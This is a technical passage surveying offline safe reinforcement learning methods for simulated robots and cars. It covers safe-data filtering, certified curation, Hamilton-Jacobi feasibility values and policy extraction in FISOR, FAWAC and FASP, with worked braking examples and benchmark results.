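FISOR alone violated the safety constraints more than twice as much as plain copying. When the data contain no violations, it classes every state as feasible and so pursues reward everywhere. Adding PROCO fixed most of this, but average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and on several tasks the robot earned almost no reward. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since the higher reward came from unsafe behaviour.

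The checking in step 3 was important. FISOR with PROCO had an average cost of 1.45 when the language model received no feedback, compared with 0.60 after up to ten rounds of feedback. Xue and colleagues also prove that a state classed as infeasible without PROCO is still classed as infeasible with it. This result applies to the estimates but not to the policy. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, adding PROCO raised LSPC's cost from 0 to 2.08 and CAPS's from 0.39 to 2.83.

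When the unsafe data was added back in stages, PROCO stayed much safer than plain FISOR while violations were scarce. With all of the unsafe data restored, PROCO had lower cost but FISOR had higher reward. PROCO also needs a state whose entries can be described in words, which is easy for distances and speeds but much harder for raw camera images.

Another option is to stay close to the safe logs instead of simulating violations. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) fit a policy to logs that never visit an unsafe state. They then raise the probability of the policy's more rewarding actions, with a penalty that keeps the result close to the fitted policy. They acknowledge that this doesn't strictly guarantee safety, because a policy fitted to safe data can still give some probability to behaviour outside that data.

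### Keeping only the safe drives

The simplest procedure for logs with both good and bad driving is to delete every drive that went over the cost limit and imitate the rest. DSRL includes this as a baseline called BC-Safe. It needs only a yes-or-no label for each drive, without value functions or a multiplier.

BC-Safe does surprisingly well. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) compared it with more elaborate methods on 15 DSRL tasks. In five of them a simulated robot has to obey a speed limit, with a cost budget of 20 per episode, and the other ten are navigation tasks with a budget of 25. All of these budgets are soft constraints. BC-Safe kept its average cost within budget on 12 of the 15 tasks. Copying all the data and COptiDICE each did so on two, CPQ on four, and CDT, a sequence model that takes a target cost as an input, on five.

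The loss in reward varies by task. On Ant, a four-legged robot, BC-Safe earned a reward of 2,871, compared with 2,876 for copying the whole dataset, while average cost fell from 175 to 6. On PointGoal1, a navigation task, reward fell from 17.5 to 10.4.

BC-Safe failed on three tasks even though every trajectory it copied was within the cost limit. On PointCircle2 its average cost was 44.2. One reason is that any trajectory up to the limit counts as safe, so the policy may copy many with a cost of 24 and end up slightly above 25. Copying errors also add up, as in any imitation learning.

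### Certifying the selection with 200 labels

BC-Safe needs somebody to judge every drive. Haroon and Fleming replace most of that work with a learned score, then test how clean the resulting selection is. Their procedure is:

1. Collect 1,000 pairs of 30-step clips, with a label for which clip in each pair is safer.
2. Train a network $V(s)$ so that the sums of its values over the two clips predict the label:

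$$P(\text{A is safer than B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\sum_A V - \sum_B V)}}.$$

3. Score each drive by the average of $V$ over all its states.
4. Draw 200 drives at random and record for each whether it went over budget.
5. Use those labels to choose how many of the top-scoring drives to keep.
6. Train a policy by behaviour cloning on the drives kept.

Averaging in step 3 is necessary because the comparisons determine only sums over clips. If $V$ is too high in one state and too low in the next, the sum can still be right.

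Step 5 begins with the strictest selection, the top 15% of drives, and tests whether more than a fraction $\alpha$ of it could be unsafe. Suppose there are 2,000 drives, so the top 15% contains 300, and 30 of the 200 labelled drives fall among them. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the selection misses the target if at least 76 of its 300 drives are unsafe. The test assumes exactly 76 and calculates the chance of finding as few unsafe drives among the 30 as the labels show. For $k$ unsafe labels, this is the hypergeometric probability

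$$p = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{\binom{76}{i}\binom{224}{30-i}}{\binom{300}{30}}.$$

If four of the 30 are unsafe, $p$ is about 0.08, which is below the chosen error level $\delta = 0.1$, so the selection passes. With five, $p$ is about 0.18 and it fails. With so few labels, a selection therefore passes only if its observed unsafe share is well below 25%.

After a pass, the procedure tests the top 20%, then the top 25%, and so on up to 70%. It stops at the first failure and certifies the last selection that passed. Testing several selections doesn't increase the overall chance of error, because the procedure can certify a selection that misses the target only if it first passes the earliest such selection in the sequence, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

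The guarantee is that

$$\Pr[\text{a certificate is issued and more than } \alpha \text{ of the selection is unsafe}] \le \delta,$$

where the probability is over the random draw of the 200 drives. It needs no assumption about the quality of the score. But it doesn't mean that an issued certificate is right 90% of the time. When Haroon and Fleming repeated the draw thousands of times, PointGoal1 received a certificate in 65% of draws, and 7% of those were wrong. Ant received one in under 1% of draws, and every one was wrong. A certificate for a dataset that rarely gets one is weak evidence.

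If even the top 15% fails, the procedure issues no certificate. It uses the same 200 labels to estimate a cautious lower bound on the share of safe drives, keeps that share of the drives, starting from the highest scores, and reports the selection as uncertified. More labels help only if some selection on the list is clean enough. Otherwise, the chance of a certificate stays at or below $\delta$ regardless of the number of labels. When the selections are only slightly cleaner than $\alpha$, the number of labels needed can be large. PointGoal1's cleanest selection was 12.7 percentage points below $\alpha$, and 140 labels were enough for a certificate in half the draws. CarGoal2's cleanest selection was only 3.7 points below, and the same success rate took 1,064 labels.

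With 200 labels, the policies stayed within budget on 12 of the 15 tasks, the same number as BC-Safe, but only four of the 15 selections received a certificate. Part of this gap comes from the yes-or-no label, which treats a drive with a cost of 26 as fully unsafe when the budget is 25.

The learned score contributed less than one might expect, since a classifier trained directly on the 200 labels, with no clip comparisons, led to safe policies on 11 tasks. The comparisons help mainly by leaving all 200 labels free for the test. All the labels were simulated from the benchmark's costs, and the clips came from the quarter of drives with the highest cost and the quarter with the lowest, which nobody could pick out without a cost function. Flipping up to 30% of the comparisons made the score worse but didn't push the rate of false certificates above $\delta$. The guarantee does, however, depend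 on the 200 labels being correct.

### A clean training set is not a safe policy

The certificate describes the drives in the training set and doesn't bound the cost of the policy trained on them. Guaranteeing such a bound requires running the policy.

On Swimmer, a simulated robot with a speed limit, the policy's average cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20, even though only 14.5% of the selected data was unsafe. That share was well below $\alpha$, although the 200 labels were too few to certify it. A larger selection based on the same scores gave a cost of 14.6, so the smaller one had probably left out data that the policy needed. On DroneRun, a flying task outside the main 15, the policy had zero cost, but its reward fell from 383 to 42, and the certificate would not show that drop.

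A certificate is still useful for deciding what to do with the data. Haroon and Fleming retrained CDT on certified selections from the four tasks, and all 36 runs stayed within budget. On CarGoal1, CDT's cost fell from 36.9 to 6.8, but its reward also fell from 26.1 to 7.5. On the certified tasks, they could also keep only the higher-reward half of the selection without going over budget. Doing this on Hopper, which had no certificate, raised the average cost to 82 against a budget of 20.

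### Whole drives or single steps

Deleting a whole drive because of one scrape may be less wasteful than it seems. Weighted behaviour cloning, the last step of IQL, could instead keep every drive and give more weight to its safer steps, but Haroon and Fleming argue that this often fails even when the safety values are exact, because avoiding a hazard takes a series of actions that belong together.

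The proof uses a simple corridor. At each step a driver either stays clear of the wall or brushes it, and the state records only how far along the corridor the car is. Suppose 20% of drivers always stay clear, and the rest stay clear with probability 0.7 at each step. Then 76% of the logged actions at each step are safe. Because the state doesn't show which kind of driver took an action, a policy that copies the data stays clear 76% of the time at each step, and its chance of completing 20 steps without touching the wall is 0.4%.

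Giving safe steps $W$ times the weight of unsafe ones raises the probability of a safe action to

$$\frac{0.76\,W}{0.76\,W + 0.24}.$$

For $W = 20$, this is 98.4% per step. The chance of a clean run is then 21% over 100 steps and practically zero over 1,000, the episode length in many of these benchmarks. A 99% chance of a clean run over 1,000 steps would require a weight ratio of about 31,000. Keeping only the clean drives solves the problem for episodes of any length, provided the logs contain at least one clean drive.

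The experiments covered nine of the 15 tasks and used the true cost of each step and the true discounted future cost.

| Safety information | How training used it | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|
| True cost of each step | Reweighting steps | 2 of 9 |
| True discounted future cost | Reweighting steps | 1 of 9 |
| Score learned from clips | Reweighting steps | 7 of 9 |
| True label for each drive | Keeping whole drives (BC-Safe) | 8 of 9 |
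| Score learned from clips | Keeping whole drives | 8 of 9 |

With the true step costs, the running robot HalfCheetah reached a cost of 235 and Ant reached 169, against a budget of 20. The learned score did better, apparently because it also falls in the states leading up to a violation, whereas the true cost is zero until the violation happens. But some of its seven successes came with much lower reward. HalfCheetah earned 544 with reweighted steps, compared with 2,124 with whole drives, and Hopper earned 76, compared with 998.

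Cutting drives into clips causes a similar problem. BC-Safe stayed within budget on 12 of the 15 tasks when it copied whole drives, but on two when it copied every truly safe clip, including those from bad drives.

Reweighting does keep some tasks within budget. It did so throughout on CarGoal1, and five of the 11 configurations tested on PointGoal1 were safe. Haroon and Fleming had predicted in writing that no setting of the temperature or the cap on the weights would bring PointGoal1 or two other difficult navigation tasks within budget. Sharper weights on PointGoal1 reduced the cost from 30.5 to 16.4 and earned a reward of 10.8, compared with a cost of 8.8 and a reward of 7.5 from keeping whole drives. None of the nine configurations tested on CarGoal2 or PointGoal2 was safe. Reweighting probably works on some tasks because real states, unlike the corridor's, partly record the effects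 of earlier actions. A car that has just swerved is in a different place from one that hasn't, so the policy can continue the right manoeuvre.

The result is a reason for caution about any method that only makes unsafe steps less likely, since a small remaining probability adds up over a long drive. It applies less clearly to region-based methods such as FISOR, which also weight single steps but can drop an action entirely if it leads out of the estimated safe region. Dropping an action amounts to an infinite weight ratio, and the corridor proof no longer applies if the estimates are right. Haroon and Fleming's comparison doesn't include FISOR. Their exact values measure what the logged drivers went on to do, whereas a feasibility value assumes the safest possible actions from then on.

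Keeping only whole drives also gives up stitching, which combines good segments from different drives. If the best line through the first bend appears only in a drive that later scraped the wall, the car never learns it. Filtering this way also removes any skilful recovery after a scrape, so the policy has little to copy once something has gone wrong.

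## Learning which states can still be kept safe

Keeping only clean drives throws away the good parts of drives that went wrong elsewhere. To use those parts, an algorithm has to determine for each state whether the car can still avoid the wall. The recorded cost doesn't show this, because a crash can become unavoidable several steps before the car touches anything.

### A braking car, worked by hand

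A car drives on a road divided into cells, and its speed is the number of cells it moves per step. Under full braking, it slows by one unit at each step before moving. From speed 3, it moves 2 cells, then 1, then stops, so it needs 3 free cells ahead.

| Step | Speed | Free cells left, starting with 3 | Free cells left, starting with 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Hits the wall |
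| 3 | 0 | 0 | – |

With 2 free cells, the car is already impossible to keep safe at the start, although its recorded cost stays at 0 until the second step. The stopping distance at speed $v$ is $v(v-1)/2$ cells, which is 6 at speed 4 and 10 at speed 5.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, turns this reasoning into one number per state, the feasibility value:

$$V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

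For each policy, there is a worst (highest) value of $h$ that the car will ever meet when it starts from state $s$. The value $V_h^*(s)$ is the lowest of these worst values across all policies. The feasible region is the set of states with $V_h^*(s) \le 0$.

For the braking car, let $h$ be minus the number of free cells, so that overrunning by one cell gives $h = 1$. Starting with 3 free cells, full braking produces the values $-3, -1, 0, 0$. The worst is 0, so the state is feasible, but with no free cells left over. Starting with 2 free cells, the values are $-2, 0, 1, 1$. The worst is 1, and no other policy does better, so the state is infeasible. With $d$ free cells at speed $v$, the feasibility value is $v(v-1)/2 - d$.

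The value of an action, $Q_h^*(s,a)$, is the worst $h$ that the car will meet if it takes action $a$ now and the safest actions afterwards. With 3 free cells at speed 3, full braking has a value of 0. Coasting for one step would leave the car at the wall at speed 3, so its value is 3. With 6 free cells, coasting is still safe, because it leaves 3 free cells at speed 3. The driver can therefore keep up speed until the last moment when braking still works, and a method that finds the whole feasible region gives up no more reward than safety requires.

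An action with $Q_h^* \le 0$ always leads to another feasible state, where at least one such action is available. By induction, a policy that chooses only these actions never leaves the feasible region. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) states this result for the exact values and adds that a learned approximation doesn't have the same guarantee.

Control engineers traditionally compute the region on a grid, using a known model of the system. The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026, *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*). At 100 grid values per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) states that nobody can practise online under extreme driving conditions,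 so its method learns the value for cars from a fixed dataset.

### The feasible Bellman operator

The worst violation from now on happens either now or later. The feasibility value therefore obeys a recursion, like the reward values earlier:

$$V_h^*(s) = \max\bigl\{h(s),\; \min_a V_h^*(s')\bigr\}.$$

With 3 free cells at speed 3, $h$ is $-3$, and braking leads to 1 free cell at speed 2, which has a value of 0. The larger of $-3$ and 0 is 0, as before.

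This equation is correct, but it has too many solutions. If a car is permanently parked with 5 free cells, its next state is the same as its current one, so the equation becomes $V = \max\{-5, V\}$, which every number from $-5$ upwards satisfies. If the network's initial estimate is 10, no update will correct it, and the algorithm will treat the parked car as impossible to keep safe. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, explains that guaranteed convergence needs a contraction, meaning that each update shrinks the gap between any two candidate value functions by at least a fixed factor.

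Fisac and colleagues obtained one in 2019 by adding a discount factor. Zheng and colleagues use their version, called the feasible Bellman operator, to compute the training target for each logged step:

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\bigl\{h(s),\, V_h(s')\bigr\}.$$

For the parked car with $\gamma = 0.99$, the equation becomes $V = 0.01 \times (-5) + 0.99\,V$, and its only solution is $-5$. Each exact update now shrinks the error in a wrong guess by at least 1%, so an error of 10 falls below 0.1 after 459 updates.

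*λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that makes the average episode 100 steps long. The learned value approaches the exact feasibility value only as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the learned region differs from the true one even without network error.

### Only the logged actions count

The recursion needs the value of the safest action in the next state. As with reward, a search over all actions would find the ones whose danger the network underestimates most. Zheng and colleagues avoid the search by fitting $V_h$ to the logged actions with a reversed expectile loss:

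$$L_{\text{rev}}(u) = |\tau - \mathbb{1}(u > 0)|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s).$$

At $\tau = 0.9$, logged actions less dangerous than the current estimate get a weight of 0.9, and more dangerous ones get 0.1. The estimate therefore moves towards the value for the safest logged action. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the estimated safe region approaches the largest set of states in which the car can stay safe using only actions that the logged drivers sometimes chose. The estimate still counts a state as lost if only an unlogged action could save it, so it errs on the side of caution.

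With $\tau = 0.9$, the learned region can be a good deal smaller than that. Suppose that four drivers reached the state with 3 free cells at speed 3, and only one of them braked fully. Use the constructed $h$, which is $-1$ in a safe state and $M = 25$ in a violation, and ignore discounting. The safe action has a value of $-1$ and the other three have 25. The expectile $m$ balances the two pulls:

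$$0.9\,(m + 1) = 0.1 \times 3\,(25 - m),$$

which gives $m = 5.5$. The state counts as infeasible, although a logged action would have saved the car.

More generally, let a share $q$ of the logged actions in a state be safe. The expectile is at most 0 only if $\tau q \ge (1-\tau)(1-q)M$, or

$$q \ge \frac{(1-\tau)M}{\tau + (1-\tau)M}.$$

For $\tau = 0.9$ and $M = 25$, about 74% of the drivers must have acted safely. Raising $\tau$ to 0.99 lowers the requirement to 20%. The effect matters mostly near the edge of the region, since every ordinary action is safe far from the wall. But it can spread inward, because wrongly counting a state as lost also makes the actions leading to it look dangerous.

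Keswani and colleagues use the same $h$ and the same loss, but they discard any logged step where the state's value is positive and the action's value is zero or less. They reason that such a pair of values contradicts the definition of $V_h^*$ as the minimum over actions. In the calculation above, the one driver who braked has this pair of values, so discarding such steps may remove some of the most useful recoveries in the logs.

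Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of $\tau$ on a small task in which a vehicle had to reach a target while avoiding two round hazards. They could compute the true region for this task by simulating maximum braking while steering away from the hazards. The dataset had 100,000 steps, half from a trained policy and half from a random one. Smaller values of $\tau$ gave a smaller learned region, as expected from the formula, which they consider acceptable because a smaller region tends to produce safe policies. On a benchmark task, a larger $\tau$ made the policy more aggressive but had little effect on whether it stayed within the cost limit.

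Missing states are a more serious problem than missing actions. The networks learn $V_h$ and $Q_h$ only where the logs have data, and Zheng and colleagues note that restricting actions by $Q_h$ protects the policy only if the logs cover the states it will visit. They give this as one likely reason their method, FISOR, still has some violations. When trained on a tenth of the same data, FISOR became slightly less safe but still met the cost limits, while the competing methods they tested exceeded them.

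Small errors in the value matter most near zero, where they can change whether a state is classed as safe. Zheng et al. and Keswani et al. each train two networks for $Q_h$ and use the larger, more pessimistic estimate. The emergency-braking method in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* weights each logged state by about $1/|V_h|$, so a state with a value of 0.1 counts roughly 50 times as much as one with a value of 5.

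### Discounting hides distant danger

Discounting makes some states count as feasible even though a violation is unavoidable from them, but it never makes a feasible state count as infeasible. Each update mixes $\max\{h(s), V_h(s')\}$ with $h(s)$, which is never larger than that maximum, so the discounted value can't exceed the true one.

To see how many, let $V_n$ be the value of a state $n$ steps before an unavoidable violation. The violation itself has $V_0 = M$. In every earlier state $h = -1$, so

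$$V_n = -(1-\gamma) + \gamma V_{n-1}.$$

Adding 1 to both sides gives $V_n + 1 = \gamma\,(V_{n-1} + 1)$, and therefore

$$V_n = -1 + (M+1)\,\gamma^n.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the values are:

| Steps before the violation | Value with $M = 25$ | Value with $M = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 1 |
| 50 | 14.73 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 8.52 | −0.27 |
| 200 | 2.48 | −0.73 |
| 300 | 0.28 | −0.90 |
| 400 | −0.53 | −0.96 |

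The value reaches zero when $\gamma^n = 1/(M+1)$. With $M = 25$, a doomed state counts as feasible if the violation is at least 325 steps away. With $M = 1$, which Zheng and colleagues used in a separate imitation experiment, the threshold is 69 steps.

For a braking car, 325 steps is plenty, but a drone that no longer has enough battery to reach its charger may fly normally for another 400 steps. By the time its value turns positive, the drone is well past the point where turning back would have helped.

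A more informative $h$ can make this worse. Suppose $h$ is again minus the number of free cells, and the car is at speed 9 with 35 free cells. It needs 36 to stop, so even under full braking it overruns by one cell after eight steps. Yet working backwards with $\gamma = 0.99$ gives this state a discounted value of $-0.18$, so it counts as feasible. Each update mixes in 1% of the current $h$, and values like $-35$ and $-27$ outweigh an overrun of 1. The crude $h$ avoids the error, giving the same state a value of about 23. Cutting the distance-based $h$ off at $-1$ would also avoid it, giving a value of 0.85.

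El-Hajj and colleagues say that earlier discounted methods either changed the meaning of the region or lacked a matching recursion for learning. They derive an operator that has both properties, for the problem of reaching a target, and say that the safety version is analogous. In the safety version, the discount would multiply $h$ directly:

$$V(s) = \min_\pi \max_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t h(s_t).$$

A positive number multiplied by $\gamma^t$ stays positive, so the value of a doomed state has the right sign at any distance, but it shrinks as the distance grows. With $M = 25$, it is 0.45 at 400 steps and 0.001 at 1,000, while the value of a state that is safe for ever tends to 0. If a network had errors of 0.05, its values for the two kinds of state would be indistinguishable beyond about 620 steps.

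Wang and Zhang avoid shrinking values by learning a series of sets. The first set, $K_0$, contains every state without a violation. Each later set keeps only the states from which some action leads back into the previous set:

$$K_{k+1} = \{s \in K_k : \text{some action leads from } s \text{ into } K_k\}.$$

$K_k$ therefore contains the states from which the car can stay safe for at least $k$ more steps. The state with 2 free cells and speed 3 remains after the first round, because one step of braking leaves the car at the wall without hitting it. The resulting state, with no free cells and speed 2, drops out in the first round, so the original state drops out in the second.

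Each round trains a network on yes-or-no labels, and a danger 400 steps away gets the same label as one at the next step. But each round adds only one step of lookahead. Wang and Zhang stop when the share of held-out states still in the set levels off, so any danger more steps away than the number of completed rounds is missed.

If this scheme wrongly excludes a state, the state stays excluded, and the error can spread to earlier states. Wang and Zhang therefore keep a state in $K_k$ regardless of the network's output if the recorded drive continued from there for $k$ steps without a violation. Their full method met the average cost limit on all 17 benchmark tasks and had the lowest average cost of the methods compared. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but the method also checks each action at deployment, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of learning the sets.

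### Chance lets some risk through

In the examples so far, each action had one outcome, but on a wet road the same braking may or may not stop the car. Squared-error fitting averages over such outcomes, so with $M = 25$ and no discounting, the earlier threshold of $1/(M+1)$ accepts any action with at most a 3.8% chance of making a violation certain.

Risks that recur at every step are harder to see. Suppose that the car stays in the same situation, say close behind a truck, with a probability $p$ of hitting it at each step. Its value satisfies

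$$V = -(1-\gamma) + \gamma\,\bigl[pM + (1-p)V\bigr].$$

Without discounting, the solution is $V = M$ for any $p$ above zero, which is right, since a crash is certain in the end. With discounting, $V$ is at most 0 whenever

$$p \le \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma M}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $M = 25$, the bound is about 0.04% per step. Over 1,000 steps, that adds up to a crash in about one drive in three.

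$M$ therefore has several effects, which the table shows for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\tau = 0.9$. The first and third rows leave out discounting.

| Effect on the learned region | $M = 25$ | $M = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of logged actions that must be safe | 74% | 10% |
| Longest warning of an unavoidable violation | 324 steps | 68 steps |
| Largest single risk that counts as safe | 3.8% | 50% |
| Largest risk per step that counts as safe | 0.04% | 1% |

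A large $M$ gives earlier warning and allows less risk, but discards more states that a minority of drivers handled well. Zheng and colleagues' rule for choosing $M$, based on the average predicted value, doesn't directly control any of these quantities.

Classical reachability instead assumes that disturbances always take their worst case. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this robust definition, but its discounted equation for random outcomes again averages over the next states. Planning for the worst outcome is also difficult with logs alone, because they may not contain the worst outcome of a given action. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that disturbances and probabilistic constraints are hard for FISOR.

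Wang and Zhang's sets don't solve this problem either, because their theorem doesn't cover random outcomes. If every action in some state has a 50% chance of causing a crash, half the labels are still positive, and the state can easily pass the low threshold meant to protect rare good actions.

### Replacing the feasibility value with a cost value

With so many ways to go wrong, one might ask whether the feasibility value is worth the trouble. Zheng and colleagues' ablation on Bullet-Safety-Gym, mentioned earlier, replaced it with the cost value $V_c$ and counted a state as feasible only if $V_c$ was almost zero. The results for each task were:

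| Task | Reward, cost value | Reward, feasibility value | Normalised cost, cost value | Normalised cost, feasibility value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntRun | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| BallRun | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| CarRun | −0.33 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| DroneRun | −0.11 | 0.30 | 5.12 | 0.55 |
| AntCircle | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BallCircle | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| CarCircle | 0.01 | 0.40 | 2.16 | 0.11 |
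| DroneCircle | −0.21 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

CarRun shows the expected failure: the cost version was perfectly safe, but so cautious that it earned less reward than the worst logged trajectory.

The DroneRun result is more surprising, since an overly cautious policy should at least be safe. A possible explanation is that in states classified as impossible to keep safe, the policy stops pursuing reward and only minimises its estimate of future violation. If most states are classified this way, that estimate controls nearly all of the flight, including in states where it is wrong. Zheng and colleagues attribute the lower reward to the inaccurate region but don't explain the higher cost.

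The ablation is strong evidence against using a cost value with a cutoff near zero, but it doesn't test a higher cutoff.

### Looser versions of the feasible region

*FAWAC* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a more generous cutoff. It counts a state as feasible if some policy can keep its discounted future cost at or below $\kappa$, with $\kappa = 7.32$. Small errors no longer matter much, but the constraint is now soft. If each step of contact costs 1, a car that can't avoid seven steps against the wall, starting now, still counts as feasible because the discounted cost of those steps is 6.79.

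Their method trains the policy by weighted behaviour cloning, with a penalty on actions that raise future cost. One variant, FAWAC-M, learns a separate penalty weight for each state. FAWAC-P uses a fixed weight of 20 and applies it only where the estimated cost exceeds $\kappa$. The derivation assumes that every logged state is feasible, which Koirala and colleagues acknowledge may fail when unsafe policies produced some of the data. Their theory bounds the new policy's average cost by

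$$\kappa + \frac{2\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ limits the distance from the logged behaviour and $\epsilon$ is the largest average change in cost value that the new policy's actions cause in any logged state. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term is $2{,}800\,\epsilon$, so the bound is rarely of practical use.

The results were better than the bound. Koirala and colleagues tested six Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks and averaged over cost limits of 10, 20 and 40. FAWAC-P, which uses a fixed penalty, earned an average reward of 0.59 with a normalised cost of 0.17. FAWAC-M, which learns its penalty, earned 0.50 with a cost of 0.22, and FISOR earned 0.41 with a cost of 0.04. FAWAC-P earned more than FISOR on five of the six tasks. But limits this loose favour a soft constraint, because FISOR is designed to avoid all violations and doesn't use the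 extra budget.

They also made the data more tempting by deleting 90% of the trajectories with costs between 0 and 30. For such data, they reversed their assumption by treating every logged state as infeasible, and they ignored reward. This variant, FAWAC-T, stayed within a cost limit of 20 on all six tasks and still earned a reward of 0.56, since nearly all the remaining trajectories had high reward. FISOR earned 0.41 and exceeded the limit on one task, DroneRun, with a normalised cost of 2.52.

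Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, present a method called FASP, which looks for the worst moment in the near future of each logged drive. For a state and action followed by $H$ recorded steps, the score is the average of

$$\max_{0 \le t < H} \gamma^t c_t.$$

With a cost of 1 for a crash and $\gamma = 0.95$, a crash 10 steps ahead gives a score of 0.60, and one 14 steps ahead gives 0.49. FASP labels states with scores above 0.5 as unsafe, which covers roughly the last 13 steps before each crash. This works only if a violation follows fairly soon after it becomes unavoidable. Tao and colleagues state this as an assumption, but it would not hold for the drone with too little battery.

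The three methods differ in what they assume about later actions:

| Method | Value computed | Later actions | Counts as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | Worst future violation | Close to the safest logged ones | At most 0 |
| FAWAC | Total discounted cost | Close to the cheapest logged ones | At most 7.32 |
| FASP | Worst discounted cost within $H$ steps | What the logged driver did | At most 0.5 |

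FASP's score therefore depends on the driver as well as the state. If a careless driver passes through a state with 6 free cells at speed 3 and then hits the wall, FASP labels the state unsafe, although there was ample room to brake. It labels the same state safe when a careful driver passes through it, so the classifier trained on these labels learns a score between the two.

FASP then uses the labels to help train the value networks. It generates artificial states and actions, picks out the ones that look unsafe or unlike the data, and raises their cost estimates and lowers their reward estimates. It trains the policy with a Lagrange multiplier, so the final constraint is soft even though the labels come from a reachability argument.

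On nine tasks, FASP averaged a reward of 0.72 and a normalised cost of 0.08, compared with 0.48 and 0.25 for FISOR. Nearly all of FISOR's cost came from AntRun, where Tao and colleagues measured 2.31. Zheng and colleagues had reported 0.03 on that task, so the comparison depends heavily on how each group ran FISOR.

A test of the unsafe threshold on three tasks gives clearer evidence that looking ahead matters. A lower threshold labels more of the steps before a crash as unsafe.

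| Reward / cost by task | Threshold 0.95 (1 step of warning) | Threshold 0.75 (6 steps) | Threshold 0.50 (14 steps) | Threshold 0.30 (24 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 1.03 / 2.40 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.67 / 0.02 | 0.62 / 0.00 |
| PointGoal2 | 0.97 / 4.50 | 0.83 / 1.13 | 0.86 / 0.46 | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| AntVelocity | 1.21 / 2.66 | 0.89 / 1.22 | 0.83 / 0.07 | 0.41 / 0.00 |

With one step of warning, the policies were unsafe on all three tasks. Six steps were enough on CarCircle, but the other two tasks needed 14. Using 14 steps on CarCircle reduced reward by a third. At a threshold of 0.10, the policy on AntVelocity earned no reward. The right amount of warning probably depends on how quickly each robot can stop or turn. Tao and colleagues found the right amount by running the trained policies, which a designer with only logs can't do.

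## Extracting a policy that stays in the safe region

A feasibility value sorts states and actions into safe and unsafe, but the car still needs a policy. Searching all possible actions for the fastest one with $Q_h \le 0$ would again select actions for which the networks' estimates are most wrong.

FISOR, the method of Zheng and colleagues, reweights the logged actions instead. The policy has a different goal in each kind of state:

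- In a feasible state, it should earn as much reward as possible, using only actions with $Q_h \le 0$.
- In an infeasible state, it should ignore reward and make the worst future violation as small as possible.

In both cases, the policy must also stay close to the logged behaviour.

Which violation counts as smallest depends on $h$. If $h$ measures distance, a car that can't stop in time will brake fully and overrun by one cell rather than coast and overrun by four. But the constructed $h$ gives every violation the same value of 25, so the options' values differ only through discounting. The policy then delays the crash as long as possible, regardless of its severity.

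### The weights

In each state, the policy should have a high average advantage without moving far from the logged behaviour $\pi_\beta$. Suppose a price $\mu$ applies to each unit of distance, measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[A(s,a)] - \mu\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

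Setting the derivative to zero gives $\pi$ proportional to $\pi_\beta \exp(A/\mu)$. With $\alpha = 1/\mu$, FISOR's full solution is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, w(s,a),$$

$$w(s,a) = \begin{cases} \exp(\alpha_1 A_r(s,a)) & \text{if } V_h(s) \le 0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a) \le 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } V_h(s) \le 0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a) > 0 \\ \exp(-\alpha_2 A_h(s,a)) & \text{if } V_h(s) > 0 \end{cases}$$

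Here $A_r$ is the reward advantage from IQL, and $A_h = Q_h - V_h$ is negative for actions safer than the state's estimated value. In theory, each state has its own temperature, determined by the allowed distance from the data, but Zheng and colleagues set the temperatures $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ to 3 and 5 on every task.

Return to the four logged actions at the bend, and suppose that light braking now leads to an unavoidable scrape. If the drivers chose the four actions equally often, the result is:

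| Logged action | $A_r$ | $Q_h$ | $\exp(3A_r)$ | Weight $w$ | Share of new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake almost to a stop | −5 | −0.9 | 0.0000003 | 0.0000003 | Almost 0 |
| Brake hard | −3 | −0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.2% |
| Brake moderately | −1 | −0.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 99.8% |
| Brake lightly | +1 | 2.4 | 20.1 | 0 | 0 |

The policy picks the fastest action that stays in the safe region. If moderate and hard braking both have $Q_h \leq 0$, they count as equally safe, even though moderate braking brings the car closer to danger.

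The weights at this bend add up to only 0.05. If light braking were safe, they would add up to about 20, and the bend would count roughly 400 times as much in training. With unlimited data and a perfect network, this wouldn't matter, because only the relative weights of the actions within each state affect the solution. A real network trades off accuracy between states, so it may learn least about the states where the fastest action is unsafe.

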